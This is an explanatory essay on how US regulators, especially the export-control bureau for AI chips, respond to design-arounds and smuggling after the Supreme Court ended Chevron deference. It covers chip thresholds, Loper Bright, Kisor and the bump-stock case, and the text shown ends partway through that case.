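# Whether AI regulators can adapt to evasion after the end of judicial deference

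## How are rules evaded, and how can a regulator respond?

For most US technology rules, Congress passes a statute in general terms and an agency fills in the details with regulations that it can revise as products change. Companies and foreign states change their conduct in response, often to get around the latest regulations. For forty years, US courts gave agencies some room to respond by accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. This practice was called Chevron deference, after a 1984 Supreme Court case. The Court ended it in June 2024, as governments were starting to write rules for artificial intelligence (AI). How much the change hampers an agency that wants to close a loophole depends on the type of evasion and the legal instrument the agency chooses in response.

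Controls on the export of AI chips are an unusually well-documented example of such a contest. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs them, mainly under powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). According to the summary in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), ECRA directs BIS to control items that could serve military programs threatening the United States or its allies, help spread weapons or undermine US foreign policy. BIS, rather than the statute, sets the speed limit for chips. It does so in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which include a long list of controlled items under numbered entries. An exporter whose product fits an entry must get a licence before sending it to certain destinations.

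Under the first AI-chip rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), officials reviewed most applications for China under a presumption of denial. In January 2026 the government loosened the controls by moving some advanced chips to case-by-case review, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

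### Covert breach and design-around

Evasion is getting the result that a rule's makers wanted to prevent, whether by secretly breaking the rule, as a smuggler does, or by staying within its wording, as a product designer might. Some writers use the word only for secret breaches. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports* uses "sidestepped (we won't say evaded)" for what the chipmaker Nvidia did. *Where the Chips Fall*, a study by the think tank CSIS, likewise treats smuggling separately from technical gaps in the thresholds. The distinction matters in law because only the secret breach is an offence.

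Covert breaches rely on false names and false descriptions. Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip design software, sold to Central South CAD Center, an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology. The university was on the Entity List, the BIS register of foreign parties who need a licence to buy US goods. Miller & Chevalier report that Cadence admitted 61 violations, pleaded guilty to unlicensed exports and faced penalties and forfeitures of $140 million. On a larger scale, China's Huawei used shell companies to buy more than two million advanced chip dies (the bare pieces of silicon) from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, according to *The H20 Problem*, a paper from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank.

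A buyer can also deceive the factory about the chip itself. BIS had told factories to treat a design with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory as a warning sign. It later described how a customer could order a chip with just under 50 billion transistors, then have a separate packaging firm build it into a product above the legal limit. The rules clearly cover this conduct, but it is hard for the regulator to detect.

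A design-around is a product or arrangement built to fall just outside a rule's wording. It can be public, and it is lawful unless the rule or a separate ban on evasion covers it. To stop it, the regulator must either change the rule or persuade a court that the rule already applies.

Firms can also evade export controls by using a subsidiary instead of a redesigned chip. BIS long applied the Entity List only to the names and addresses on it, so the list didn't cover a listed firm's unlisted subsidiaries. In September 2025 it extended the list to any company in which listed parties own half or more. It suspended the change within two months, during trade talks with China, and set a new start date of 10 November 2026.

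A company that misjudges the limits of a rule's wording breaches the rule, even if it believed its workaround was legal. Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, moved assembly and testing to South Korea after the US government added one of its customers to the Entity List. Its compliance staff reasoned that the work done there made the machines foreign goods, but they relied on a test from customs law that does not appear in the EAR. In February 2026 the company agreed to pay about $252 million, the statutory maximum.

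Fixed numerical thresholds are easy to design around because engineers can see exactly how much to cut. A threshold is also a proxy for something harder to measure. BIS is concerned about chips that help train AI for weapons and surveillance, but its regulations need a measurable limit, such as operations per second. When that measure doesn't closely track a chip's usefulness for training, a designer can reduce operations per second to meet the limit while keeping much of the chip's usefulness.

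A vaguer rule would be harder to design around, but exporters would struggle to know whether they were breaking it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) ran into this problem with its first chip rule. When it revised the thresholds, it recorded one commenter's point that the calculation depended on the word "operations", which the rule did not define and the industry did not use consistently (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). BIS agreed that the measure was ambiguous and wrote a more exact one. This gave exporters the clarity they had asked for, but it also showed chip designers more exactly what to design around.

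### From a letter to a statute

Congress passes a statute, normally with the President's signature. An agency makes regulations under the statute and publishes them in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. It can seek penalties against anyone who breaks them. The agency can also issue guidance, which explains how it understands the law but binds nobody by itself, and individual orders, which bind only the person or company they are addressed to.

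A court reviewing an agency's action can ask whether the statute authorized it and whether the agency followed the right procedure, which for most agencies means the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). If the agency wants to punish a company, the court can also ask whether the company had fair notice, meaning that it could have known beforehand that the law forbade its conduct. ECRA exempts BIS from much of this review, but most other agencies that might regulate AI are fully subject to it.

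The fastest response is for BIS to send an is-informed letter, which tells a named company that it needs a licence for stated items, uses or customers. This can stop a shipment at once. Fair notice is rarely a problem because the company is told in writing, but BIS may lack authority, since the letter has to rest on a power already in the regulations. BIS can also send a milder "red flag" letter. According to IFP, this doesn't stop shipments, but it makes the company aware of warning signs and therefore obliges it to investigate them. Some export rules apply only to sellers who know, or have reason to believe, what their goods are for, and a seller who has received such a letter would struggle to claim ignorance. Neither letter binds a competitor with a similar product.

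A regulator can respond with guidance within days or weeks. In January 2023 BIS posted answers to questions about which activities of Americans abroad its semiconductor rules covered. That October it wrote the substance of those answers into the regulation. This second step was worth taking because guidance should only explain existing duties. An agency that uses guidance to create a new duty has skipped the procedure for making rules, and a company can object that it acted before the guidance appeared.

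An interim final rule binds everyone and takes effect at once, with public comment afterwards. Most agencies must show good cause to issue one. BIS does not have to, because ECRA exempts it from the APA's requirements for advance notice, public comment and a delayed effective date. For the rule it released on 7 October 2022, BIS also relied on a separate APA exemption for military and foreign affairs. Parts of that rule took effect the same day, and the chip thresholds took effect two weeks later.

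Exporters asked for more notice of future controls. BIS replied that a six-month delay would have let buyers in China stockpile equipment and parts. Later events support BIS's argument. Plans to control high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, leaked nearly six months before the controls came in December 2024, and according to IFP, Huawei used that time to stockpile a year's supply.

In ordinary rulemaking, the agency publishes a proposal, takes comments, answers them and then issues a final rule, which often takes a year or more. A rule made this way is the hardest to challenge on procedural grounds, and the comments can expose mistakes before they do damage. One commenter, for example, reminded BIS that the government did not fully understand many aspects of commercial supply chains. But publishing a proposal also gives the people it would affect time to act before the rule takes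 effect.

A new statute is the slowest option, and Congress may never pass one. But a statute can give an agency authority it lacks, which the agency can't gain through careful procedure.

### The chip thresholds of 2022 and 2023

BIS and Nvidia went through this cycle twice in little more than a year. The 2022 rule put AI chips into a new entry on the control list, numbered 3A090. The entry covered a chip only if it both exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more and scored at least 4,800 on a measure of processing power. That score is the number of trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, which adjusts for chips running faster on shorter numbers.

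Nvidia's A100, then a leading chip for training AI, only just met both conditions. NVIDIA (2021) lists a link speed of 600 GB/s and 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives a score of 4,992. For Chinese customers, the company produced the A800, which had a link speed of 400 GB/s and virtually the same main specifications otherwise, according to HotHardware. Reducing the link speed was enough to take the chip outside the rule, which covered only chips that met both conditions.

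A spokesperson said that the A800 met "the US Government's clear test" and "cannot be programmed to exceed it", according to eeNews Europe's *Nvidia hobbles A100 chip to meet US export control rules*. The second phrase closely follows the wording of regulation 3A090, which covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the higher speed.

Nvidia then released the H800, a version of the newer H100. Nvidia would not disclose the exact differences, but Reuters reported that the H800's link speed was about half that of the H100, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia creates pared back H100 GPU for export to China called H800*. The H800 was on sale for nearly seven months before the United States blocked it. According to IFP, it was among the chips that the Chinese company DeepSeek largely used to train its V3 and R1 models.

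BIS concluded that chips below its limits could train AI nearly as well as those above them. In Rhodium Group's *All In* (2023), the research firm credits the agency with recognizing the flaws in its thresholds and reworking them substantially within a year. The rule of October 2023 dropped the link-speed test. (In one reply to a commenter BIS wrote that it "retains this parameter", but the new text of 3A090 contains no such test, and the text is what binds.) In place of the old score BIS defined total processing performance, or TPP:

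TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, added up over all processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate, in trillions per second, for multiplying two numbers and adding a third (D = A × B + C). Most of the arithmetic in AI consists of this operation. Manufacturers count it as two operations, so the formula multiplies MacTOPS by 2. The result is usually the speed on the datasheet, excluding any gain from skipping zeros in the data. For the A100, the formula gives 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992, the same as its score under the old measure.

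The other new measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic dies in square millimetres, counting only dies made with modern, non-planar transistors. BIS added it to stop buyers from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips". If Nvidia had cut an A100 design in half, each half would have had a TPP of 2,496, below 4,800, but the same performance density as the full chip, because the area would have halved too.

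From November 2023 a data-center chip fell under 3A090 if it met any one of these conditions:

- a TPP of 4,800 or more;
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of 5.92 or more;
- a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92;
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

Chips that met only the third or fourth condition could still go to China without a licence if the exporter notified BIS first and BIS did not object. The A800 met the first condition regardless of its link speed. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Readying H20 AI GPU for Chinese Market* reports that the rule ended sales of both the A800 and the H800 in China.

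Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, met none of the four. It runs at 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368, which is 32 below the 2,400 threshold. Its density is 2.9, against a limit of 3.2, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024). With the link-speed test gone, Nvidia gave the H20 a 900 GB/s link, faster than the A100's. In 2022 Nvidia had cut link speed and kept the processing power, but a year later it cut processing power instead.

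| Chip | TPP | Link speed | Under 3A090 from October 2022? | Under 3A090 from November 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | about 4,992 | 400 GB/s | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 GB/s | No | No |

Nvidia redesigned its chips within weeks of the rule, which came out on 17 October 2023 and took effect on 17 November. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) reported in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* on 9 November that Nvidia already had samples, and that the H20 was over 20% faster than the banned H100 at inference, the work of running a model after training. Inference depends heavily on memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its memory, which neither TPP nor density measures. IFP proposed adding a threshold for memory bandwidth, arguing that inference had since become central to building advanced models as well as to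 using them.

A chip outside one rule may still fall under another. The EAR also restrict how buyers use chips, forbidding unlicensed supply for a "supercomputer" in China. Before a government letter to Nvidia restricted the H20, IFP argued that pending Chinese orders for 1.3 million of them very likely broke this rule, because the buyers could stay under its limits only by spreading the chips over some 500 data centers with fewer than about 2,700 in each. The arithmetic is persuasive, but the argument depends on inferring the buyers' plans, whereas anyone can check a chip's TPP from its datasheet.

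### Rewriting a regulation and rereading a statute

BIS did not need a new interpretation of ECRA for either its 2022 rule or its 2023 revision. Congress had given BIS the power to control items for national security reasons and had left the technical description of those items to the agency. BIS added the 600 GB/s test to its own regulation in 2022 and removed it in 2023, under the same statute. A judge reviewing that change would not need to resolve an ambiguity in the statute to decide the case, so the loss of Chevron deference would do little to weaken BIS's position.

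An agency is in a weaker position when the workaround lies outside what the statute plainly covers. ECRA gives BIS power over the export, reexport and in-country transfer of items. A Chinese company that rents time on chips in a foreign data center may never receive an item, and BIS cannot change that by revising the numerical thresholds in the EAR. It has to argue that the 2018 statute already covers the conduct, and since 2024 courts have decided that question for themselves.

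## What did the end of Chevron deference change?

From 1984 to 2024, Chevron deference usually let an agency choose between two plausible readings of a statute and later switch to the other. Since June 2024, judges have made that choice, and they must look for the meaning the statute had when Congress passed it.

### Chevron's two steps and the Brand X rule

The Chevron case was about air pollution. The Clean Air Act required permits for new or modified "stationary sources", and Congress had not made clear whether a source was one piece of equipment or a whole factory. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) let states treat a whole factory as one source. A company could then add a polluting machine without a permit if it cut emissions elsewhere on the site.

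The Supreme Court upheld the EPA's rule and set out a two-step test for later cases. A judge first used the ordinary tools of interpretation to see whether Congress had "directly spoken to the precise question at issue". If it had, the judge applied the statute regardless of the agency's view. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge had to accept any permissible reading by the agency, even if she would have chosen another. The Court reasoned that filling a gap in a statute often means choosing a policy, and that agencies have expert staff and answer to an elected President.

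The EPA had changed its definition of a source over the years, but the Court still deferred to the agency. An appeals court later ruled that cable internet included a "telecommunications service", a category that brings heavier regulation. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) then classified it as an "information service". In National Cable & Telecommunications Association v. Brand X Internet Services (2005), the Supreme Court held that the FCC's reading prevailed over the earlier ruling because the appeals court had not found the statute unambiguous. The Court also said that an agency's unexplained change of reading was at most a reason to strike down the new reading as arbitrary.

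The FCC used this freedom to move broadband into the more heavily regulated category in 2015 and out again in 2017, and the courts largely upheld both changes. It moved broadband back in 2024, just before the Supreme Court overturned Chevron. In January 2025 a federal appeals court interpreted the statute without deferring to the agency, held that broadband was an information service, and struck down the 2024 order.

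### The best reading of a statute

Fishing companies challenged a federal rule that made some Atlantic herring boats pay for the observers they had to carry, and two appeals courts upheld the rule under Chevron. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), six Supreme Court justices overruled Chevron and sent both cases back.

Chief Justice John Roberts based the decision on section 706 of the APA, which says a reviewing court "shall decide all relevant questions of law". It sets lenient tests for reviewing an agency's findings of fact and policy choices, but no such test for its readings of law. Roberts concluded that Congress wanted judges to use their own judgment on legal questions.

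Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, replied that section 706 sets no standard, lenient or strict, for reviewing an agency's reading of the law. She argued that a judge who finds an agency's reading reasonable has also decided a question of law. She pointed out that the Court had deferred to agencies in leading cases of the 1940s, shortly before Congress passed the APA. In one, it accepted a labor agency's view that newsboys were "employees". Roberts answered that those cases only applied a legal term to particular facts. Kagan saw no real difference, because deciding whether newsboys are employees is a way of deciding what "employee" means.

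Her point about the 1940s is strong, but whoever was right, Roberts based the majority opinion on a statute, so Congress could in principle order courts to defer under a particular law. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote separately that such deference would violate the Constitution even if a statute required it.

The Regulatory Review's *The End of the Chevron Era* (2024) identifies the ruling's most important premise as the claim that every statute has a single best reading. Under Chevron, courts had treated an ambiguity as a sign that Congress wanted the agency to decide. Roberts called this a fiction. He wrote that many ambiguities are accidents and that judges resolve them every day in disputes that involve no agency. He also rejected readings that are merely reasonable, writing that if a reading "is not the best, it is not permissible".

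Kagan doubted that a best reading always exists. One of her examples was the Endangered Species Act, which protects any "distinct" population of a species. Washington State's western gray squirrels live apart from others of their species but differ little genetically. Neither a dictionary nor the rest of the statute settles whether that makes them distinct, and she thought biologists were better placed than judges to decide.

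Judges may still take an agency's view into account, but they don't have to agree with it. Under Skidmore v. Swift & Co. (1944), its weight depends on how thoroughly the agency considered the question, how sound its reasoning is and whether it has been consistent. Roberts wrote that an agency's reading may be especially useful if the agency adopted it around the time the statute passed and has kept to it since. A reading may also carry more weight if it rests on facts within the agency's expertise.

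The Court also left its older decisions in place. If a court upheld a specific agency action under Chevron, that holding remains precedent, and a challenger cannot overturn it merely by showing that the court relied on Chevron.

### Why a changed reading is harder to defend

Suppose a statute requires safety tests from anyone who "develops" a powerful AI model, and the agency first tells companies that this means training a model from scratch. As a design-around, a company buys a trained model and makes it far more capable without running the tests. The agency then announces that "develops" includes major improvements to an existing model.

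Under Chevron, a judge would have asked whether "develops" could reasonably have that meaning. It could, so the agency would probably have won. A judge now has to decide what "develops" meant when Congress passed the statute. The company can cite the agency's original explanation in its favor, and the agency's new view carries less Skidmore weight because it came late and contradicts the old one.

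| Situation | Under Chevron and Brand X | Since June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The agency changes its reading before any court has ruled | The court upheld the new reading if it was reasonable | The court upholds it only if it is the best reading, and may count the change against it |
| A court has already read an ambiguous statute differently | The agency's new reading could replace the court's | The court's reading stands until a court overrules it or Congress amends the statute |
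| A court once upheld the agency's old reading as reasonable | The agency could still switch to another reasonable reading | The old ruling stands, and it is unsettled how far it prevents a switch |

A statute whose meaning is fixed at enactment can still apply to later technology. Roberts took the idea of fixed meaning from Wisconsin Central v. United States (2018), a case about whether "money" in a 1937 tax law included company shares. The Court held that it did not, but added that a statute can have new applications as the world changes. "Money" always means a medium of exchange, although what people use as one may change. The agency in the AI example could therefore still win, but it would have to show that "develops" always covered major improvements and that its first explanation was a mistake. The federal gun agency has made similar arguments about devices that firearm makers designed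 to fall outside old statutes.

How much agencies have lost depends partly on how often they used their freedom to change position. Roberts wrote that Chevron let an agency change positions "as much as it likes", leaving the public uncertain. Lisa Schultz Bressman and Kevin Stack tested this claim using decisions from 2004 onward by the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court that hears many challenges to federal rules. According to Vanderbilt Law School's *The Myth of Regulatory Whiplash*, they found that agencies rarely reversed a reading once a court had upheld it under Chevron. This weakens the Court's complaint about instability. The finding is less reassuring for an agency facing a new workaround, because that agency may well want to change a reading that no court has examined.

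### Using the ruling to repeal rules

An agency can also invoke the best reading of a statute to regulate less. In a memorandum of 9 April 2025, *Directing the Repeal of Unlawful Regulations*, President Trump ordered agencies to find and repeal regulations that conflicted with any of ten Supreme Court decisions, including Loper Bright. He told them to skip public comment wherever the APA's "good cause" exception allowed it, on the grounds that comment is unnecessary when the law requires the repeal.

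The objection is that skipping notice and comment shuts the public out of the most disputed question, whether the regulation is lawful. Under the APA, repealing a regulation is rulemaking and normally needs the same notice and comment as issuing one. Courts have read the good-cause exception narrowly. Loper Bright changed how judges review regulations but did not declare any regulation unlawful. An agency may be right that a regulation exceeds the best reading of its statute, but people who depend on the regulation may have good arguments that it doesn't, and comments let the agency hear them before acting. The memorandum's reasoning works only where a court has already decided whether the regulation is lawful.

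Later that month, the two federal wildlife agencies followed the ordinary procedure and published for comment a proposal to delete their definition of "harm" to endangered species, which the Supreme Court had upheld under Chevron in 1995. They argued that the definition did not match the statute's best meaning. Stevenson (2026) reported in *Trump bets Chevron’s fall lets him rewrite rules for imperiled wildlife* that one of the administration's biggest environmental rollbacks would be at risk if the courts disagreed with its view of the law.

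If an agency repeals a rule because it concludes that the statute never authorized it, a later loophole can be harder to close, since a company can quote that conclusion against the agency for years. An agency that repeals a rule because it now prefers a lighter policy keeps the power to bring the rule back.

### Powers and judgments that courts still respect

Sometimes the best reading of a statute is that Congress left a decision to the agency. Roberts described three ways Congress does this. It may expressly let an agency define a term, as when it exempted certain babysitters and companions from wage law "as such terms are defined and delimited by regulations of the Secretary". It may let an agency fill in the details of a scheme. Or it may use a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". In each case the judge works out the limits of the agency's power and checks that the agency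 reasoned properly within them, but does not choose the policy.

One panelist in Thomson Reuters' *Loper Bright Has Not Yet Led to an Anti-Reg Tsunami* said that courts look for a statute that gives the agency some discretion, and that a general power to make rules does not by itself entitle the agency to deference. An AI statute that told an agency to "issue rules to carry out this Act" would therefore give the agency less protection than one that told it to define "powerful model" and update the definition as appropriate.

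Courts decide the limits of even those powers that Congress expressly gives an agency. Federal law lets a court shorten a prison sentence for "extraordinary and compelling reasons", and Congress told the US Sentencing Commission to describe what those reasons are. In 2023 the Commission added unusually long sentences to the list, which let judges consider some later changes in the law. In May 2026 the Supreme Court held six to three in *Rutherford v. United States* that a change in sentencing law that Congress had not made retroactive could not be such a reason. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Lenity After Loper Bright* recounts that Justice Amy Coney Barrett cited Loper Bright to explain that the Commission could give the phrase meaning only within boundaries that Congress set and courts discern.

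Courts also still defer to agencies on facts and predictions. Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County (2025) concerned a planned railway to carry crude oil out of Utah. An appeals court had faulted the federal rail agency for not studying the effects of the extra drilling and refining that the line might encourage. The Supreme Court reversed, distinguishing between interpreting a statute, which judges do for themselves, and using discretion that a statute grants to an agency. It held that a court must be at its "most deferential" when an agency makes predictive or scientific judgments, as quoted in Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Supreme Court to Revisit Stinson Deference*. An agency makes such a judgment when it decides whether a chip below a given speed can still train an advanced AI model.

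An agency may also change its policy if it explains why. The leading case is FCC v. Fox Television Stations (2009). The FCC had long tolerated an isolated swear word on live television, then decided to treat one as indecent. The Supreme Court held that the FCC had to acknowledge the change, stay within the statute and give good reasons, but did not have to prove the new policy better than the old one. An agency must explain itself in more detail if it contradicts its own earlier findings of fact, or if people have made serious commitments based on the old policy. In FDA v. Wages and White Lion (2025), makers of flavored vaping liquids accused the Food and Drug Administration of changing its requirements after they had applied for approval. The Court applied the Fox test and found no unlawful change of position.

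An agency that wants to catch a workaround therefore has reason to present its response as a new policy under an existing power, if it honestly can. If it instead announces a new meaning for a word in the statute, it has to persuade a judge that the word always had that meaning. BIS could defend its 2023 chip thresholds as a new policy because it explained why it was replacing the 2022 measure. A company that had spent heavily on a chip to fit the old limits could argue that it relied on them. Under Fox, the agency would then have to explain the change more fully, but it would not have to keep the old limits.

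### An agency's reading of its own regulations

A separate doctrine, long named after *Auer v. Robbins* (1997), covers agencies' interpretations of their own regulations. Under it, courts accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous regulation it had written unless that reading was plainly wrong. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the Supreme Court voted five to four to keep the doctrine but made it harder to use.

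A judge must now use all the ordinary tools of interpretation before finding the regulation "genuinely ambiguous". The agency's reading must then be reasonable, represent its official position, draw on its expertise and reflect its considered judgment. A new reading that unfairly surprises companies gets no deference, and this last condition matters most when an agency is responding to a workaround.

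The argument that Chinese orders for Nvidia's H20 chip broke the "supercomputer" ban shows where the doctrine could matter. The ban is in the EAR, so BIS would be interpreting a term from its own regulations if it adopted that argument. Under Kisor it could ask a court to defer, provided that "supercomputer" was genuinely ambiguous on the point and exporters had fair warning. (ECRA's exemption of BIS from much of the APA complicates the question of whether a court would review the matter at all.)

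Kisor was still good law in early December 2026, but a case before the Supreme Court, Beaird v. United States, could weaken it. Kendrick Beaird, who had a felony record, was convicted of possessing a gun whose magazine held 17 rounds. The federal sentencing guidelines recommend a longer sentence for a gun that can take a "large capacity magazine." They do not define the phrase, but the Sentencing Commission's commentary says it means a magazine that holds more than 15 rounds. Under Stinson v. United States (1993), courts treat such commentary as binding unless it is plainly inconsistent with the guideline. Reason's *A new Supreme Court case tests the limits of judicial deference* (2026) explains that the question in Beaird is whether courts should still defer to the commentary that much.

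The United States (2026) argued in its brief that Stinson, read in light of Kisor, still often requires deference. It had argued earlier that the Court did not need to reconsider Kisor itself. In Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *SCOTUS Appoints Amicus to Defend Stinson Deference* (2026), Ryan Mulvey doubts that the Court can avoid the subject. If a statute always has a single best meaning, a regulation would seem to have one too. Mulvey was a lawyer for the fishing companies in Loper Bright and has an interest in extending the ruling.

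At the hearing on 13 October 2026, the justices seemed skeptical of ending deference to the commentary, according to Law360's *Justices Wary Of Weakening Sentencing Commentary*. Some worried that thousands of prisoners might ask for new sentences. Justice Neil Gorsuch feared that a ruling for the government would leave a "pretty big hole" in the Court's rejection of deference, but Law360's *Could A Criminal Sentencing Case Upend Loper Bright?* found his colleagues less troubled. The Court had not ruled by early December. It could decide the case narrowly, because the Commission, unlike an ordinary regulator, belongs to the judicial branch.

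Even if Kisor survives, agencies cannot be sure how judges will apply it. In *The End of Administrative Pragmatism?*, Hammond and Walker (2026) reviewed every court decision that cited Kisor in its first five years and concluded that lower courts had neither appreciated nor embraced the approach Kagan set out in her opinion for the Court. In an earlier article, *Stare Decisis and Administrability*, Hammond and Walker (2025) used the experience with Kisor to consider how lower courts might apply Loper Bright. On that evidence, a new Supreme Court test may take years to become settled practice.

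### How often agencies have won since 2024

The most detailed count so far is *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (Goodwin and Holm, 2026), written for the Center for Progressive Reform, a group that favors stronger regulation. It covers 91 cases in which a lower court seriously engaged with some part of the new test during the first 14 months after the ruling. It counts a case as a win for the agency if the court agreed with the agency's reading of the statute, though in a few of those cases the court struck down the rule for another reason.

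| How the court resolved the question | Cases | Agency wins |
|---|---|---|
| It followed an older precedent based on Chevron | 5 | 5 (100%) |
| It found the statute unambiguous | 19 | 4 (21%) |
| It found that the statute gave the agency discretion | 18 | 16 (89%) |
| It chose the best reading and used Skidmore factors | 15 | 8 (53%) |
| It chose the best reading without Skidmore factors | 34 | 19 (56%) |
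| All cases | 91 | 52 (57%) |

For comparison, Barnett and Walker (2017), in *Chevron in the Circuit Courts*, studied 1,558 agency interpretations of statutes that federal appeals courts reviewed between 2003 and 2013 in decisions citing Chevron. The courts upheld 71% of them. The rate was nearly 25 percentage points higher when a court applied Chevron deference than when it did not. The new rate of 57% is 14 points lower than the overall rate of 71%.

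The two figures are not a clean before-and-after comparison, because Barnett and Walker studied only appeals courts and the mix of subjects may differ. Companies and agencies also adjust to a new rule. Companies may bring cases they would once have thought hopeless, which lowers the agencies' win rate, while agencies may give up their weakest readings of the law, which raises it. A small change in the rate could therefore hide a large change in what agencies attempt.

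The result for delegated powers fits the Court's reasoning well, although it rests on only 18 cases. The low rate for unambiguous statutes is harder to interpret. A judge who is convinced that an agency is wrong is likely to call the statute clear, so the label may partly result from the agency's loss. Goodwin and Holm advise agencies to argue that their statutes are ambiguous. This may help less than one would expect from the numbers, since judges must now find the best reading of ambiguous statutes too.

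Skidmore respect made no visible difference to the outcomes, but 15 cases are too few to rule out an effect. In a few cases, courts used the Skidmore factors against the agency, for example because its reading departed from its past practice. An agency that reinterprets a statute to stop a workaround runs the same risk.

Lawyers at the Justice Department, which defends agencies in court, regard the change as modest. One of them, Lindsay Clayton, told the panel covered by Thomson Reuters that there had been no "massive unwinding of the regulatory state" and that win rates were fairly consistent so far. *Courts Back Agencies Despite Loper Bright Ruling, DOJ Says* (Lucero, 2026) reported the department's view that appeals courts had mostly upheld agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. Goodwin and Holm themselves describe an emerging consensus that the ruling has changed judges' rhetoric more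 than the outcomes of cases. The Supreme Court had stopped relying on Chevron to uphold agencies' readings after 2016, well before it overruled the doctrine in 2024.

Others see a large change. Kagan wrote in her dissent that the majority had given itself power over every open question of regulatory law, however much the answer depended on expertise or policy. Supporters of the ruling can agree that the change is large but welcome it. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026) treats the fall in the agencies' win rate as a sign that judges are doing what the Court told them to do.

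Individual cases show that the new test can decide the result. A Labor Department rule limited how much untipped work employers could give waiters while paying them the lower minimum wage for tipped staff. A trial court upheld the rule under Chevron, but the appeals court applied Loper Bright and struck it down. *Loper Bright in Action* (2025), from the Office of Congressional Workplace Rights, gives the case as a good example of how the law has changed. Because both courts judged the same rule under the same statute, the case is better evidence of Loper Bright's effect than a comparison of averages.

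Goodwin and Holm did not separate new readings from long-held ones, so their 57% does not show how an agency fares when it reinterprets a statute to stop a workaround. Such an agency usually has no older precedent to rely on and can expect little Skidmore respect. Unless the statute gives it discretion over the disputed point, its chances are probably worse than average.

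## How have courts treated agencies that reread a law to catch a workaround?

The US Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) has twice in recent years reread an old gun law to cover a product designed to fall outside it. The Supreme Court ruled against ATF on bump stocks in June 2024 and for it on gun-parts kits in March 2025. The bump-stock ruling came two weeks before the Court overruled Chevron, but the justices did not treat ATF's reading as binding in either case, so the two can be compared.

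### Bump stocks

The National Firearms Act of 1934 defines a machine gun as a weapon that can shoot "automatically more than one shot" by "a single function of the trigger", without manual reloading. An ordinary semiautomatic rifle falls outside that definition because the shooter has to work the trigger again for every shot.

A bump stock lets the same rifle fire much faster. It replaces the part that rests against the shoulder with a casing in which the rest of the gun can slide. The shooter keeps the trigger finger still on a ledge and pushes the gun forward with the other hand. Each shot's recoil drives the gun backward, away from the finger, which resets the trigger. The forward push then bumps the trigger into the finger and fires the next shot. A rifle with a bump stock fires 400 to 800 rounds a minute. A skilled sport shooter without one manages about 180, and the military's M16,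 which is a machine gun, fires 700 to 950.

On more than ten occasions, under several administrations, ATF concluded that rifles with bump stocks were not machine guns. It changed its view after October 2017, when a gunman using bump stocks killed 58 people and wounded more than 500 at a music festival in Las Vegas. Members of Congress proposed bills to ban the devices, but none became law. In 2018 ATF issued a rule that read "single function of the trigger" to mean a single pull "and analogous motions". The rule classed bump stocks as machine guns and gave owners 90 days to destroy or surrender them, or risk prosecution. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who wanted a ban, warned that only legislation could ban bump stocks.

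Michael Cargill surrendered two bump stocks under protest and sued. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for him by six votes to three in *Garland v. Cargill* (2024). Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that the "function" of a trigger is the movement that sets off a shot. With a bump stock, the trigger still has to move, release and reset for each shot, so each bump is a separate function. Thomas added that the rifle does not fire "automatically" either, because the shooter must maintain the right forward pressure with the other hand. He also found ATF inconsistent, because it agreed that an ordinary rifle is not a machine gun even though a shooter can bump-fire one without any device.

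Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting with two colleagues, argued that a "function of the trigger" is something the shooter does, and that one pull starts the whole burst. Her best evidence was the 1934 testimony of the National Rifle Association's president, who proposed the phrase and told Congress that a machine gun keeps firing after "a single pull of the trigger". The House and Senate committee reports described the definition the same way. The majority relied on dictionaries and diagrams of a trigger and did not discuss this history, which is a real gap in an opinion about what words meant in 1934. But the testimony also gives the majority some support, because the same witness said that a pistol shooter must release the trigger and pull it again for a second shot, and a bump stock also releases the trigger between shots.

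The justices also disagreed about how much a law's purpose should count when someone designs around it. Courts have long presumed against reading a law in a way that would let offenders "elude its provisions in the most easy manner", as the Supreme Court put it in 1824. ATF argued that Congress restricted machine guns because the shooter doesn't have to work the trigger for every shot, and that the same is true of a bump stock. Sotomayor quoted a manufacturer's boast that its product was "the closest you can get to full auto and still be legal". She also cited *Abramski v. United States* (2014), in which the Court declined to read another gun law in a way that made it easy to evade.

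Thomas replied that the presumption guards only against readings that make a law useless. Under his reading, the 1934 Act still covered every traditional machine gun, and ATF could hardly call that reading useless after holding it for almost a decade. He wrote that Congress could have defined machine guns by their rate of fire but chose to define them by the action of the trigger.

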